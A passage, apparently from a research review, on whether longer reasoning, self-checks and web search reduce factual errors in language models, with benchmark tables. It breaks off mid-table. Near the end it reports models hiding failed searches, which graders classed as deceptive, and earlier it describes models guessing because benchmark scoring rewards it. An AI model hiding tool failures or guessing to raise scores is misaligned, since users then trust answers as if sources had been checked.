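The content of the trace matters too. On simple questions, traces list candidate answers, describe searches and mention related facts, but rarely contain a derivation. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts help the model recall the answer, an effect they call factual priming. Psychologists think that bringing one idea to mind similarly makes connected ideas easier for people to recall.

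The researchers used Gemini models to extract the facts from each trace and delete any that only repeated the question or revealed either the correct answer or the one the model had chosen. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered the question with reasoning off and the remaining facts in its prompt. For comparison, it also answered with a prompt of similar length that repeated "There is no factual information in the context."

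The facts worked much better than the filler and recovered most of the gain in pass@k from reasoning. When the researchers replaced the trace with the list of facts and left reasoning on, the model did better still. On EntityQuestions, it matched full reasoning with far fewer tokens. A stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

When the model was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, it said Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then deleted the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list with reasoning off. It again answered Birendra. When given filler of the same length instead of the list, it named the seventh king. Unlike many facts, this one is part of a sequence. Listing the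 kings is arguably a way of working out the answer as well as a memory aid, since the model does not need to have stored Birendra's number.

### When the recalled facts are false

Recalling related facts is risky because the model may make them up, as gpt-oss-20b did when it cited a CV and a website to support the wrong year for John Mylopoulos. Gekhman and colleagues measured how often false facts accompany wrong answers. They used a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check every fact in up to 100 traces per question. They discarded traces that had no facts or that included facts the checker could not confirm or refute, and called a trace clean if all its facts were correct.

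On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of reasoning traces with no false facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Question difficulty alone could explain this gap, because a model that knows little about a subject will get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared traces containing false facts with clean traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the success rate of the traces with false facts against that of the clean traces. If false facts made no difference, the fitted line would have a slope of about 1, but the slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

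This effect is much smaller than the raw percentages suggest, so much of the raw gap probably comes from hard questions. Even these slopes may exaggerate the effect, because some of the success rates rest on as few as ten traces, and chance variation in such rates flattens a fitted line even when there is no real effect. The checker was also told to mark a fact incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so some of the "false" facts may be true but obscure. And the comparison cannot establish that the false fact caused the wrong answer, since a trace that has already gone wrong may produce both. Still, the pattern is strong enough that the researchers went on to test choosing among traces by checking their facts.

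### Facts never stored and facts not recalled

How much reasoning can help depends on how many of a model's errors involve facts it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to count these errors in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. The title refers to facts the model never stored (empty shelves) and facts it stored but can't recall (lost keys).

The researchers built a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. To test whether a model has stored this fact, they give it the Wikipedia text up to Paterson's name, then either have it finish the sentence or ask it for the name. The model must answer without reasoning. They count the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers on either task are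 correct.

Recall is a harder test. The model gets four questions without the Wikipedia text, two asking for the bassist and two for the band, and must answer each one correctly in more than half of its attempts. The other four questions are multiple-choice versions. The researchers tested 13 models with and without reasoning and collected eight answers to each question.

The table shows the percentage of facts in each group. The last column is the share of failures that involve a stored fact.

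| Model | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled only with reasoning | Stored but not recalled | Not stored | Failures on stored facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 8.4 | 76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 58 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 13 |

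The stronger models failed mostly on facts they had stored but could not recall. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models had stored far more facts, but the share of facts they stored and could not recall also grew, from 13% in the smallest model to 32% in the largest.

The definitions make recall failures easier to find. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but it counts as recalled only if the model passes all four questions. A model that can name Love and Money's bassist but not Paterson's band therefore has a "recall failure", though a user who asked about the bassist would get a correct answer. The surrounding text may also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried stricter and looser thresholds for counting a fact as stored or recalled, and recall failures remained a large part of the total. But they deliberately chose facts that models were likely to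 have stored, so their figures provide little evidence about more obscure subjects.

Reasoning helped mainly with facts the models had already stored. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5 to 20% of the facts they appeared not to have stored. Some correct answers in the second group may have been educated guesses, or the storage test may have missed facts that the models had stored.

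In the study's models that were trained to reason, reasoning increased both the number of questions answered correctly once in eight attempts and the number answered correctly seven or eight times. More varied guesses alone would have increased only the first number. Prompting the Gemma 3 models, which had no such training, to think step by step produced more occasional successes but fewer consistent ones. The benefit may therefore depend on how a developer trained the model, although the two groups also differ in size and many other ways.

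Reasoning helped most with facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and with questions that reverse the order in the source, such as asking for the band when the article leads from the band to the bassist. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of those from popular pages, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, against 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning added 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones. Without reasoning, GPT-5 scored nine points lower on reversed questions than on questions that follow the source's order, and reasoning reduced that gap to two points. Models did about equally well on both types when they could pick from four options, which suggests that they had stored the connection and only had trouble producing the answer.

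### Training a model to recall better

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, suspected that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code leaves models poor at using reasoning to recall facts. They found a first hint of this when adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on TriviaQA from 60.1% to 61.2% but did not improve its mathematics. Turning reasoning on had a much larger effect, raising TriviaQA accuracy from 45.2% to 60.1%.

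They then trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions, rewarding correct answers without constraining its reasoning. Accuracy on held-out TriviaQA questions rose to 70.0%. It also rose on datasets not used in training, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA, which requires linking facts. On SimpleQA it went from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Training the model on its own successful traces, without reinforcement learning, brought TriviaQA accuracy only to 63.8%.

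Training barely lengthened the traces, from an average of 94 tokens to 107 on TriviaQA, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in their reasoning. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore, then repeated the name Abdul Hamid until it settled on that answer. The trained model's whole trace was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from recalling facts more easily, which adds almost no waiting for the user. The study did not count wrong answers and abstentions separately, so it doesn't show whether the trained model makes fewer false statements on the questions it still can't answer.

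In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to answer without a reasoning trace. Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms. On Natural Questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B went from 30.2% to 46.4%. SimpleQA was again the exception, with no meaningful gain. Before training, the models could already find many of the same answers when given up to 256 attempts, so training mostly turned unlikely answers into likely ones. Training improved accuracy more than having the untrained models reason first or vote over 32 answers. Better training could therefore provide some of the recall that users now have to wait for.

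### Which errors more reasoning can repair

More reasoning can help a model recall a fact that it has stored but missed on a quick attempt. It is most likely to help with obscure facts, reversed questions and facts related to others that the model knows well. Most of the benefit comes early in the reasoning, and part of it comes from the extra computation even when the text produced is not useful. If the related facts are wrong, the same process can lead the model away from the correct answer.

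If the model never stored the fact, the user needs a search or an "I don't know". Such facts are common outside the well-known parts of Wikipedia. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts about Arab culture, in Arabic and English. They counted a fact as unknown if at most one of a model's eight answers was correct. Between 67 and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and the language.

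Reasoning only slightly increased the share of facts the models could recall. For Google's Gemma 4 12B, the share rose from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b generated about 20 times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, and its share in Arabic rose from 11.5% to 16.1%. Both models generated about twice as much text on facts they couldn't recall as on facts they could, so much of the extra time went to questions where reasoning could help least.

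These figures look far worse than those of Calderon and colleagues, partly because the facts are more obscure and the models smaller. The definitions also differ. Aijaz and colleagues asked each question without any surrounding text, so their unknown facts include some that a model has stored but cannot recall, though it is hard to say how many. The models failed all eight attempts on at least 91% of the unknown facts, which suggests that they have not stored most of them. But Yang and colleagues found that after training that did not cover the facts being tested, their models correctly answered 6 to 13% of the Natural Questions items on which 128 earlier attempts had all failed.

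A system that could predict which facts a model can recall would not have to waste time on the rest. Aijaz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of three models, recorded before the models generated any text. Given one fact that a model could recall and one that it had missed in all eight attempts, the classifier ranked the first higher 89 to 95% of the time. The researchers did not test it on facts that a model gets right only some of the time, where reasoning can help most.

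## Current leading models on AA-Omniscience

The models in the Singapore study date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. The AA-Omniscience benchmark from Artificial Analysis has results for models released as late as November 2026, some at more than one effort setting. Near the top of the effort scale, a higher setting changes a model's score by about one point. Scores differ far more between models, mostly because some models guess more often than others.

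### How Artificial Analysis writes and grades the questions

Jackson and colleagues used a program built on GPT-5 to write the questions. It took facts from official documentation and other authoritative sources on 42 topics, rewrote ambiguous questions and dropped those it couldn't repair. For example, it turned a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law into one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. To keep the questions hard, the team also tried each one on models from many companies.

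Models must answer without an explanation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the answers. It is more lenient about hedging than the SimpleQA grader. For example, if a model says it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment but suggests two philosophers, Gemini counts the answer as an abstention. But it is strict about format and marks "1.5" wrong when the correct software version is 1.5.0.

Each model answers the whole question set once. When Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times, the standard deviation of the index was below 0.005. That figure is presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, so it would be less than half a point on the published scale. A one-point difference between two settings could therefore easily be due to chance.

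In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. The new set has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. Models score two points lower on average, so comparisons across versions are approximate.

### The same model at different effort settings

The table compares settings of the same model. The GPT-5.5 figures come from a results page that Artificial Analysis published before GPT-6 came out. Most of the version 1 figures come from the page Jackson and colleagues maintained in September 2026, and most of the later figures come from its successor, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

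| Model | Version | Measure | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | Accuracy | 56% (high) | 57% (xhigh) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | Index | 44 (high) | 43 (xhigh) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | Index | 44 (high) | 43 (max) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | Accuracy | 66% (xhigh) | 67% (max) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | Accuracy | 67% (xhigh) | 68% (max) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | Accuracy | 66% (xhigh) | about 65% (max) |

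At max effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has an index of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%. Its accuracy, calculated from those two numbers, is about 65%. The index equals accuracy minus the product of the hallucination rate and the share of questions not answered correctly.

These small differences can involve long waits. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page, OpenAI's model takes 3 seconds to start its answer at low effort, 6 at medium, 37 at high, 97 at xhigh and 200 at max. The firm did not measure these times on AA-Omniscience, and short factual questions may take less time. If the times are roughly right for such questions, a user waits almost three minutes longer at max than at high, although the model's index score is no better.

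Claude Opus 5.5 may show the same change in willingness to answer that Zhao and colleagues found. Its xhigh setting ranked third on accuracy, ahead of its max setting. On the index, max ranked second and xhigh fell outside the top three, which means xhigh scored at most 46. If the firm included both settings in both rankings, Opus answered at least 19% of the questions incorrectly at xhigh and about 17% at max. The extra reasoning at max would then have made it slightly more cautious without helping it recall more.

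Effort raises scores much more on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, mostly of coding, science and office tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at max, which costs ten times as much. But much of the gain comes at the lower settings. GPT-6 Astra rises from 43 at low effort to 55 at high, and only to 57 at max. The usual diminishing returns at the highest settings may therefore partly explain why AA-Omniscience scores change so little with effort.

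All the pairs in the table lie in that upper range, so they reveal little about the effect of the first few seconds of reasoning, which doubled GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA. GPT-6 Astra's score of 44 at high effort was the best of any model and setting at the time, so its low and medium settings can't have scored higher, but they could have come close or fallen well short. There is some older evidence from Jackson and colleagues' first run of the benchmark, in which GPT-5 at minimal effort was already among the ten most accurate of the 36 models, although it guessed a great deal.

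### Differences between models

The next table shows four models' results on version 1.1. The Gemini figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The wrong-answer shares and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
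| Claude Opus 5.5, max | about 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 68% | 22% | about 69% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same index, but out of every 100 questions, Fable answers 20 more correctly and 20 more incorrectly than Argon. When Argon gives an answer, it is right about 96% of the time, compared with 76% for Fable.

The best model depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Of the four, Fable 5.1 scores highest when the penalty is below about 0.6 points, Carbon when it is between 0.6 and about four points, and Argon when it is higher. At the nine-point penalty suggested earlier for drug doses, both Claude models score far below zero.

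The newest OpenAI models guess more than their predecessor. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates at max effort of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50%. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy is second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2, so its wrong answers are a much smaller share of all questions than 59%.

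Models from the same company have changed even more over time. In November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88%, so it got about 41% of all questions wrong. Ten months later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 50% and 15% for that model on the first version of the benchmark, so it got between 7 and 8% wrong. Google had cut wrong answers by about four fifths, while accuracy fell by three percentage points.

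OpenAI made a similar change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, at max effort, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% and accuracy rose four points to 63%. The share of all questions answered incorrectly therefore halved, from about 38% to 19%. No change of effort setting in the first table produces a reduction close to this size.

### What a low hallucination rate can hide

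MiniCPM5-1B, a non-reasoning model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the September 2026 page, at 1%. A model that small stores few of the facts in the benchmark. It can reach 1% only if it almost always declines or gives a partly correct answer when it can't answer correctly.

A model that always abstains scores zero on the AA-Omniscience index. That was close to the top when the best model scored 4.8, but it is far behind now that the leaders score around 50. The Intelligence Index, however, scores accuracy and hallucination separately. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%, and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) has a weight of 5%. A program that always abstains would get all five points for non-hallucination, while Fable 5.1 gets about one and a half.

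A few faulty questions can also distort a cautious model's rate. Gemini 4 Argon's rate fell from 15% on version 1 to 4% on version 1.1, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%. This may be because a model that rarely guesses makes few real errors, so faulty reference answers account for a large part of its recorded errors. Google may also have changed Argon between the tests, since it was still rolling the model out to selected users.

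Companies' own figures can differ greatly from those of Artificial Analysis. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4%. Artificial Analysis reported 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. Both sources show a large improvement, but a reader who compared OpenAI's 2% for Astra with Argon's 15% would wrongly rank Astra ahead of Argon.

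### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces guessing to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The paper shows that the model can learn to make false statements even if every statement in that text is true.

Their proof compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Suppose someone uses a pretrained model to sort statements into true and false, calling a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The test is an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. Then

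share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × (share it sorts wrongly) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V* is the number of possible true statements, *E* is the number of possible false ones, and *δ* measures how poorly calibrated the model is, which is usually small after pretraining. Birthdays that never appear in the training text follow no pattern, so the sorting is no better than a coin toss and half of it is wrong. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so *V*/*E* is about 0.003. The model will then write false birthdays at least 99.7% of the time, less *δ*.

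Facts that appear only once in the training text are nearly as hard to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would imitate the training text poorly.

The second stage of training, post-training, turns the model from an imitator of text into an assistant, and developers could use it to teach the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers care about discourage this, because most count only correct answers. They compare the models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing.

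If a benchmark counts only right answers, a model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. The AA-Omniscience Index subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so the same guess loses 0.8 points on average. Under this scoring, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has made a small change in this direction by giving non-hallucination a 5% weight in its index. HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions with a 10% weight in the same index, still counts only correct answers.

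The recent results fit this argument. Hallucination rates fell by 40 points or more from one model to the next, which would be hard to explain if guessing were built into the technology. But the results don't establish that rewards for abstaining caused the fall, because each new model may also differ from the last in size, training data and many other respects.

### Abstaining compared with thinking longer

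For a leading model that already reasons for half a minute, better judgment about when to abstain seems to improve reliability far more than additional reasoning does. GPT-6 Astra scored about 43 on the AA-Omniscience index, compared with about 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also used about a third fewer tokens on the Intelligence Index, since it cost only 60% more to run at 2.5 times the price per token. Raising Astra's effort from high to max takes almost three minutes longer and adds no points to its AA-Omniscience score.

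A model might need long reasoning to abstain well, for example to check its memory several times before it gives up. Gemini 4 Argon used 62,000 output tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, more than twice GPT-6 Astra's 27,000, and it hallucinated much less. But Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000, and its accuracy and index on the same version of AA-Omniscience imply a hallucination rate of about 73%. These token counts come mostly from long coding and office tasks, so they are only a rough guide to how long the models reason about a factual question.

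A more cautious model can also give fewer correct answers. Argon's accuracy was five points lower than that of its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, perhaps because some of the guesses it no longer makes would have been right. When a model abstains, the user also has to look the fact up elsewhere, which uses some of the time saved by a faster response.

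## Checking claims before answering

A system can use inference compute to check a draft before it answers, rather than leave the checking to the user. It can check the draft against outside sources, such as web pages, or against the model's own memory.

Only outside sources can supply a fact that the model never stored. A model that checks its own answer still relies on what it learned in training, so the theorem of Zhao and colleagues limits a self-check just as it limits a longer reasoning trace. However, a self-check can catch an error when the model has stored the right fact but failed to use it in the draft.

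### Recognizing a fact and producing it

People often recognize a name they could not recall, and language models show a similar gap. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, for example that something called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. Further training on unrelated facts then damaged their ability to state the invented facts much more than their ability to confirm them. A model may therefore hold many facts that it can recognize but not produce, and a self-check is most useful for these.

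The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the scores of real NBA games. For games from around 2013, it gave the right score about half the time. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Suppose a system drafts 100 answers, half of them right, and shows only those that pass an equally accurate check. It will show 40 right answers and six wrong ones, so 87% of the answers shown will be right, but it will also withhold ten right answers.

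That calculation is optimistic because the researchers invented the incorrect scores themselves. A model probably rejects fewer of its own wrong answers, because it already rates them as plausible.

More reasoning didn't meaningfully improve the check's overall accuracy. At higher effort, OpenAI's models accepted more correct statements but also more wrong ones, while Google's Gemini 3 models became less biased towards accepting statements.

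Self-checks also seem to be bad at catching outdated answers. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the open models on a new version of an invented fact, the models gave the new answer but confirmed both the old and the new one as correct. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 made a milder form of this mistake with the Billboard Hot 100 music chart. They were less likely to reject a song if it had held the position a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten.

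### Chain-of-verification

An early method for self-checking came from Meta and ETH Zürich. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model work through four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer. In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
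2. The model writes questions that test the claims in the draft, such as where Hillary Clinton was born.
3. The model answers each question separately, without seeing the draft. It now places Clinton's birth in Chicago and Bloomberg's in Boston.
4. The model compares these answers with the draft and rewrites it. The new list starts with Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

The separation in the third step matters because a model that can see its draft tends to repeat the draft's errors. Within a single trace, gpt-oss-20b similarly kept returning to the wrong year for John Mylopoulos.

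Dhuliawala and colleagues tested several versions of the method on biographies written by Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. An automatic fact-checker rated 55.9% of the facts in the ordinary biographies as correct. The figure rose to 60.8% when the model wrote and answered its verification questions with the draft in view, and to 63.7% when it answered each question separately. Adding a separate step that compared each answer with the draft raised it to 71.4%.

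The biographies also got shorter, from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3. That works out to slightly fewer correct facts per biography (about 8.8, down from 9.3) and about half as many false ones (3.5, down from 7.3). The method therefore worked mainly by deleting false claims, much as a more cautious model gives fewer wrong answers by abstaining. The loss of correct answers was proportionally larger when the model had to list people with a given profession from a given city. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but correct ones also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

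The questions worked better when they were open-ended than when they asked for a yes or no. On a harder list task, 22% of the names were correct with open-ended questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

Llama 65B is far weaker than current models and did not reason before it answered. Developers now train reasoning models to look for mistakes in their own traces, so a separate checking procedure would probably help less today.

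### How often models catch their own errors

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test at Google DeepMind, reported in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions without a reasoning trace. The researchers then showed the model each answer, asked whether it was correct, and had the model answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always gave its most likely answer instead of sampling at random, so the gain did not come merely from a second draw.

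In the checking step, the model approved 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. When it replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time.

A system could also use the check to decide when to abstain. The table compares the two uses per 100 questions, with the last row calculated from the approval rates.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Right minus wrong |
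|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no check | 75.5 | 24.5 | 0 | 51.0 |
| Answer again after the check | 79.2 | 20.8 | 0 | 58.4 |
| Abstain when the check fails | 74.0 | 16.7 | 9.3 | 57.3 |

Answering again is slightly better than abstaining when the penalty is one point per wrong answer. Abstaining is better once the penalty exceeds about 1.3 points, because most of the replacement answers are wrong.

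Gemma was better at spotting errors that weren't its own. The researchers measured this with *d*′, a standard score for how well a judge separates right from wrong, where zero means no ability. Gemma scored 1.67 on its own answers, 2.57 on the most plausible wrong answers the researchers supplied, and 5.08 on wrong answers unrelated to the question. This fits the suspicion that the NBA figures overstate what a self-check can do.

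The model's internal state held slightly more information about which errors it could fix than its replies did. Kumaran and colleagues trained a classifier on that state, recorded just after the answer. Given one error that the model later fixed and one that it tried and failed to fix, the classifier ranked the first higher 61% of the time. The model's stated confidence did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance. A system with access to the internal state might use it to choose which errors to retry, though 61% accuracy is a weak basis for that choice.

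Another option is to have a different model check the answer, since it may have stored facts that the first did not. Gemini 3 Flash did better overall than GPT-5.4 on the questions of Davidson and colleagues, but when they disagreed and at least one was right, GPT-5.4 was right about 15% of the time. The two models also tended to fail on the same questions. On stock market closing prices, where each was right more than 90% of the time, they did so over twice as often as chance would predict. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

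### Choosing a trace by checking its facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested a way of using outside sources without looking up the answer itself. They had already found that traces containing false facts more often end in wrong answers, so they calculated how accurate Gemini 2.5 Flash would be if a system kept only the better traces. The table shows the expected accuracy in percent.

| Traces kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
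|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Those that state facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Those that state facts, all of them correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

A checker with web search decided which facts were correct. The calculation compares traces for the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the gains. On SimpleQA Verified, 2.3 of the 3.4 points came from keeping traces that state any facts at all, which a system could do without searching.

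The researchers simulated this using 100 samples they had already drawn for each question. They left out questions that didn't have at least one trace of each kind, which removed 25 questions from one set and 39 from the other. The process took a lot of computation because each fact needed its own call to a model with search, on top of the calls that extracted and filtered the facts. If each trace states five facts, answering one question with 100 traces takes 500 of these search calls.

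A product could use far fewer traces and checks by stopping at the first trace that passes. If half the traces passed, it would need two traces and ten checks on average. That is still a lot of computation for a gain of 3.4 points, especially as the researchers had apparently removed any statement that gave the answer away before checking began. Searching for the answer directly would almost certainly help more.

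The result may be more useful for training. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for traces whose facts are correct. The developer would then run the checks during training, so users would not have to wait for them.

### The same models with and without search

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares models with web browsing on and off. The models answered open-ended questions from LongFact, which asks about concepts or specific objects such as people and places, and wrote biographies for FActScore. OpenAI's o3 then used browsing to check every claim. The table gives the percentage of wrong claims, from the charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

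| Model | Concepts, off → on | Objects, off → on | Biographies, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| o3 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 24.2 → 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 → 3.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 | 37.7 → 5.1 |

Search helped most with biographies, where the models made the most errors from memory. It also nearly eliminated the difference between o3 and the smaller o4-mini on that test, presumably because a model that can look things up depends less on what it has stored. On concepts, which textbooks and encyclopedias cover well, o4-mini made slightly more errors with search than without.

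Web search improves accuracy much more on short, obscure questions. Without it, GPT-5 Thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% incorrectly. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.1% correct for the same model with search, and 90% for a version of GPT-4o with search. OpenAI reports 44% for GPT-4o without search. The figures with and without search come from different tests, so the exact gains are uncertain, but differences of 40 points or more leave little doubt that search helps. Because a few of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, 95% is close to the highest possible score.

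GPT-4o with search did far better than GPT-5 Thinking without search, even though GPT-4o does not reason before it answers. For questions like these, access to a source matters much more than reasoning time.

Reasoning may still help a model use what it finds online. OpenAI checked answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its answers contained a major error. For GPT-5's faster main model, the figures were 9.6% and 11.6%. These are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. The grader was a language model whose judgments matched those of human judges on only 75% of claims.

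### Errors that remain with search

HalluHard is a harder test of models that can search. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model continue each conversation with follow-up questions. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge opened the sources to check whether they supported the claim. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed on about 60% of claims without search and still about 30% with it.

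A claim can fail because its source does not exist or does not support it. One claim in the study described SimpleQA as covering "time-sensitive knowledge" and correctly cited the paper that introduced it. But that paper requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

Search makes it easier for a model to find a real source, but the model can still misreport what the source contains, and Fan and colleagues found that such errors remained common. Turning on reasoning reduced errors, but increasing the reasoning effort did not always reduce them further. Errors also became more frequent later in a conversation, as the models built on earlier mistakes.

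The 30% rate is much higher than the rates in OpenAI's tests, partly because the standard is stricter and a true statement fails if the cited page does not support it.

A model that faithfully repeats a false web page can still pass the test, because Fan and colleagues treat poor search results as a separate problem from hallucination. Davidson and colleagues warn that systems with search increasingly draw on pages written by language models. One model's false claim could then become another model's evidence. Models that tend to confirm both versions of a fact may also find it hard to choose between an outdated page and a current one.

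Checking a citation properly takes time. Many automatic checkers read only the short extracts that a search engine displays, which may leave out the table or footnote that confirms or refutes the claim. One such checker agreed with human judges on whether a source supported a claim 81.8% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the HalluHard judge, which reads full pages and PDFs. The comparison covered only about 120 claims, so the difference is about seven claims. The two human judges needed around ten hours to check them, which suggests that ordinary users will rarely do so.

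A search can also fail outright without the model mentioning it. OpenAI tested this by disabling tools such as browsing or making them return errors. Its graders classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% of GPT-5 Thinking's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a similar test, at maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to report that the search tool was unavailable ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A user who does not learn that the search failed may trust an answer from memory as if the model had looked it up.

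### Accuracy gained per second

OpenAI gives no waiting times for its browsing tests, so comparing the methods in seconds requires assumptions. The table uses an assumed writing speed of 100 tokens a second and adds half a second for each extra request. Its chain-of-verification estimate is based on a 300-token biography, 150 tokens of questions, 50 tokens for each answer and each comparison, and checks that run in parallel. For search, the table shows results for waits of 10 and 30 seconds.

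| Method | Test | Points gained | Added wait | Points per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, first 477 reasoning tokens | SimpleQA | 21 | 4.8 s | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about 1,000 further tokens | SimpleQA | under 2 | 10 s | under 0.2 |
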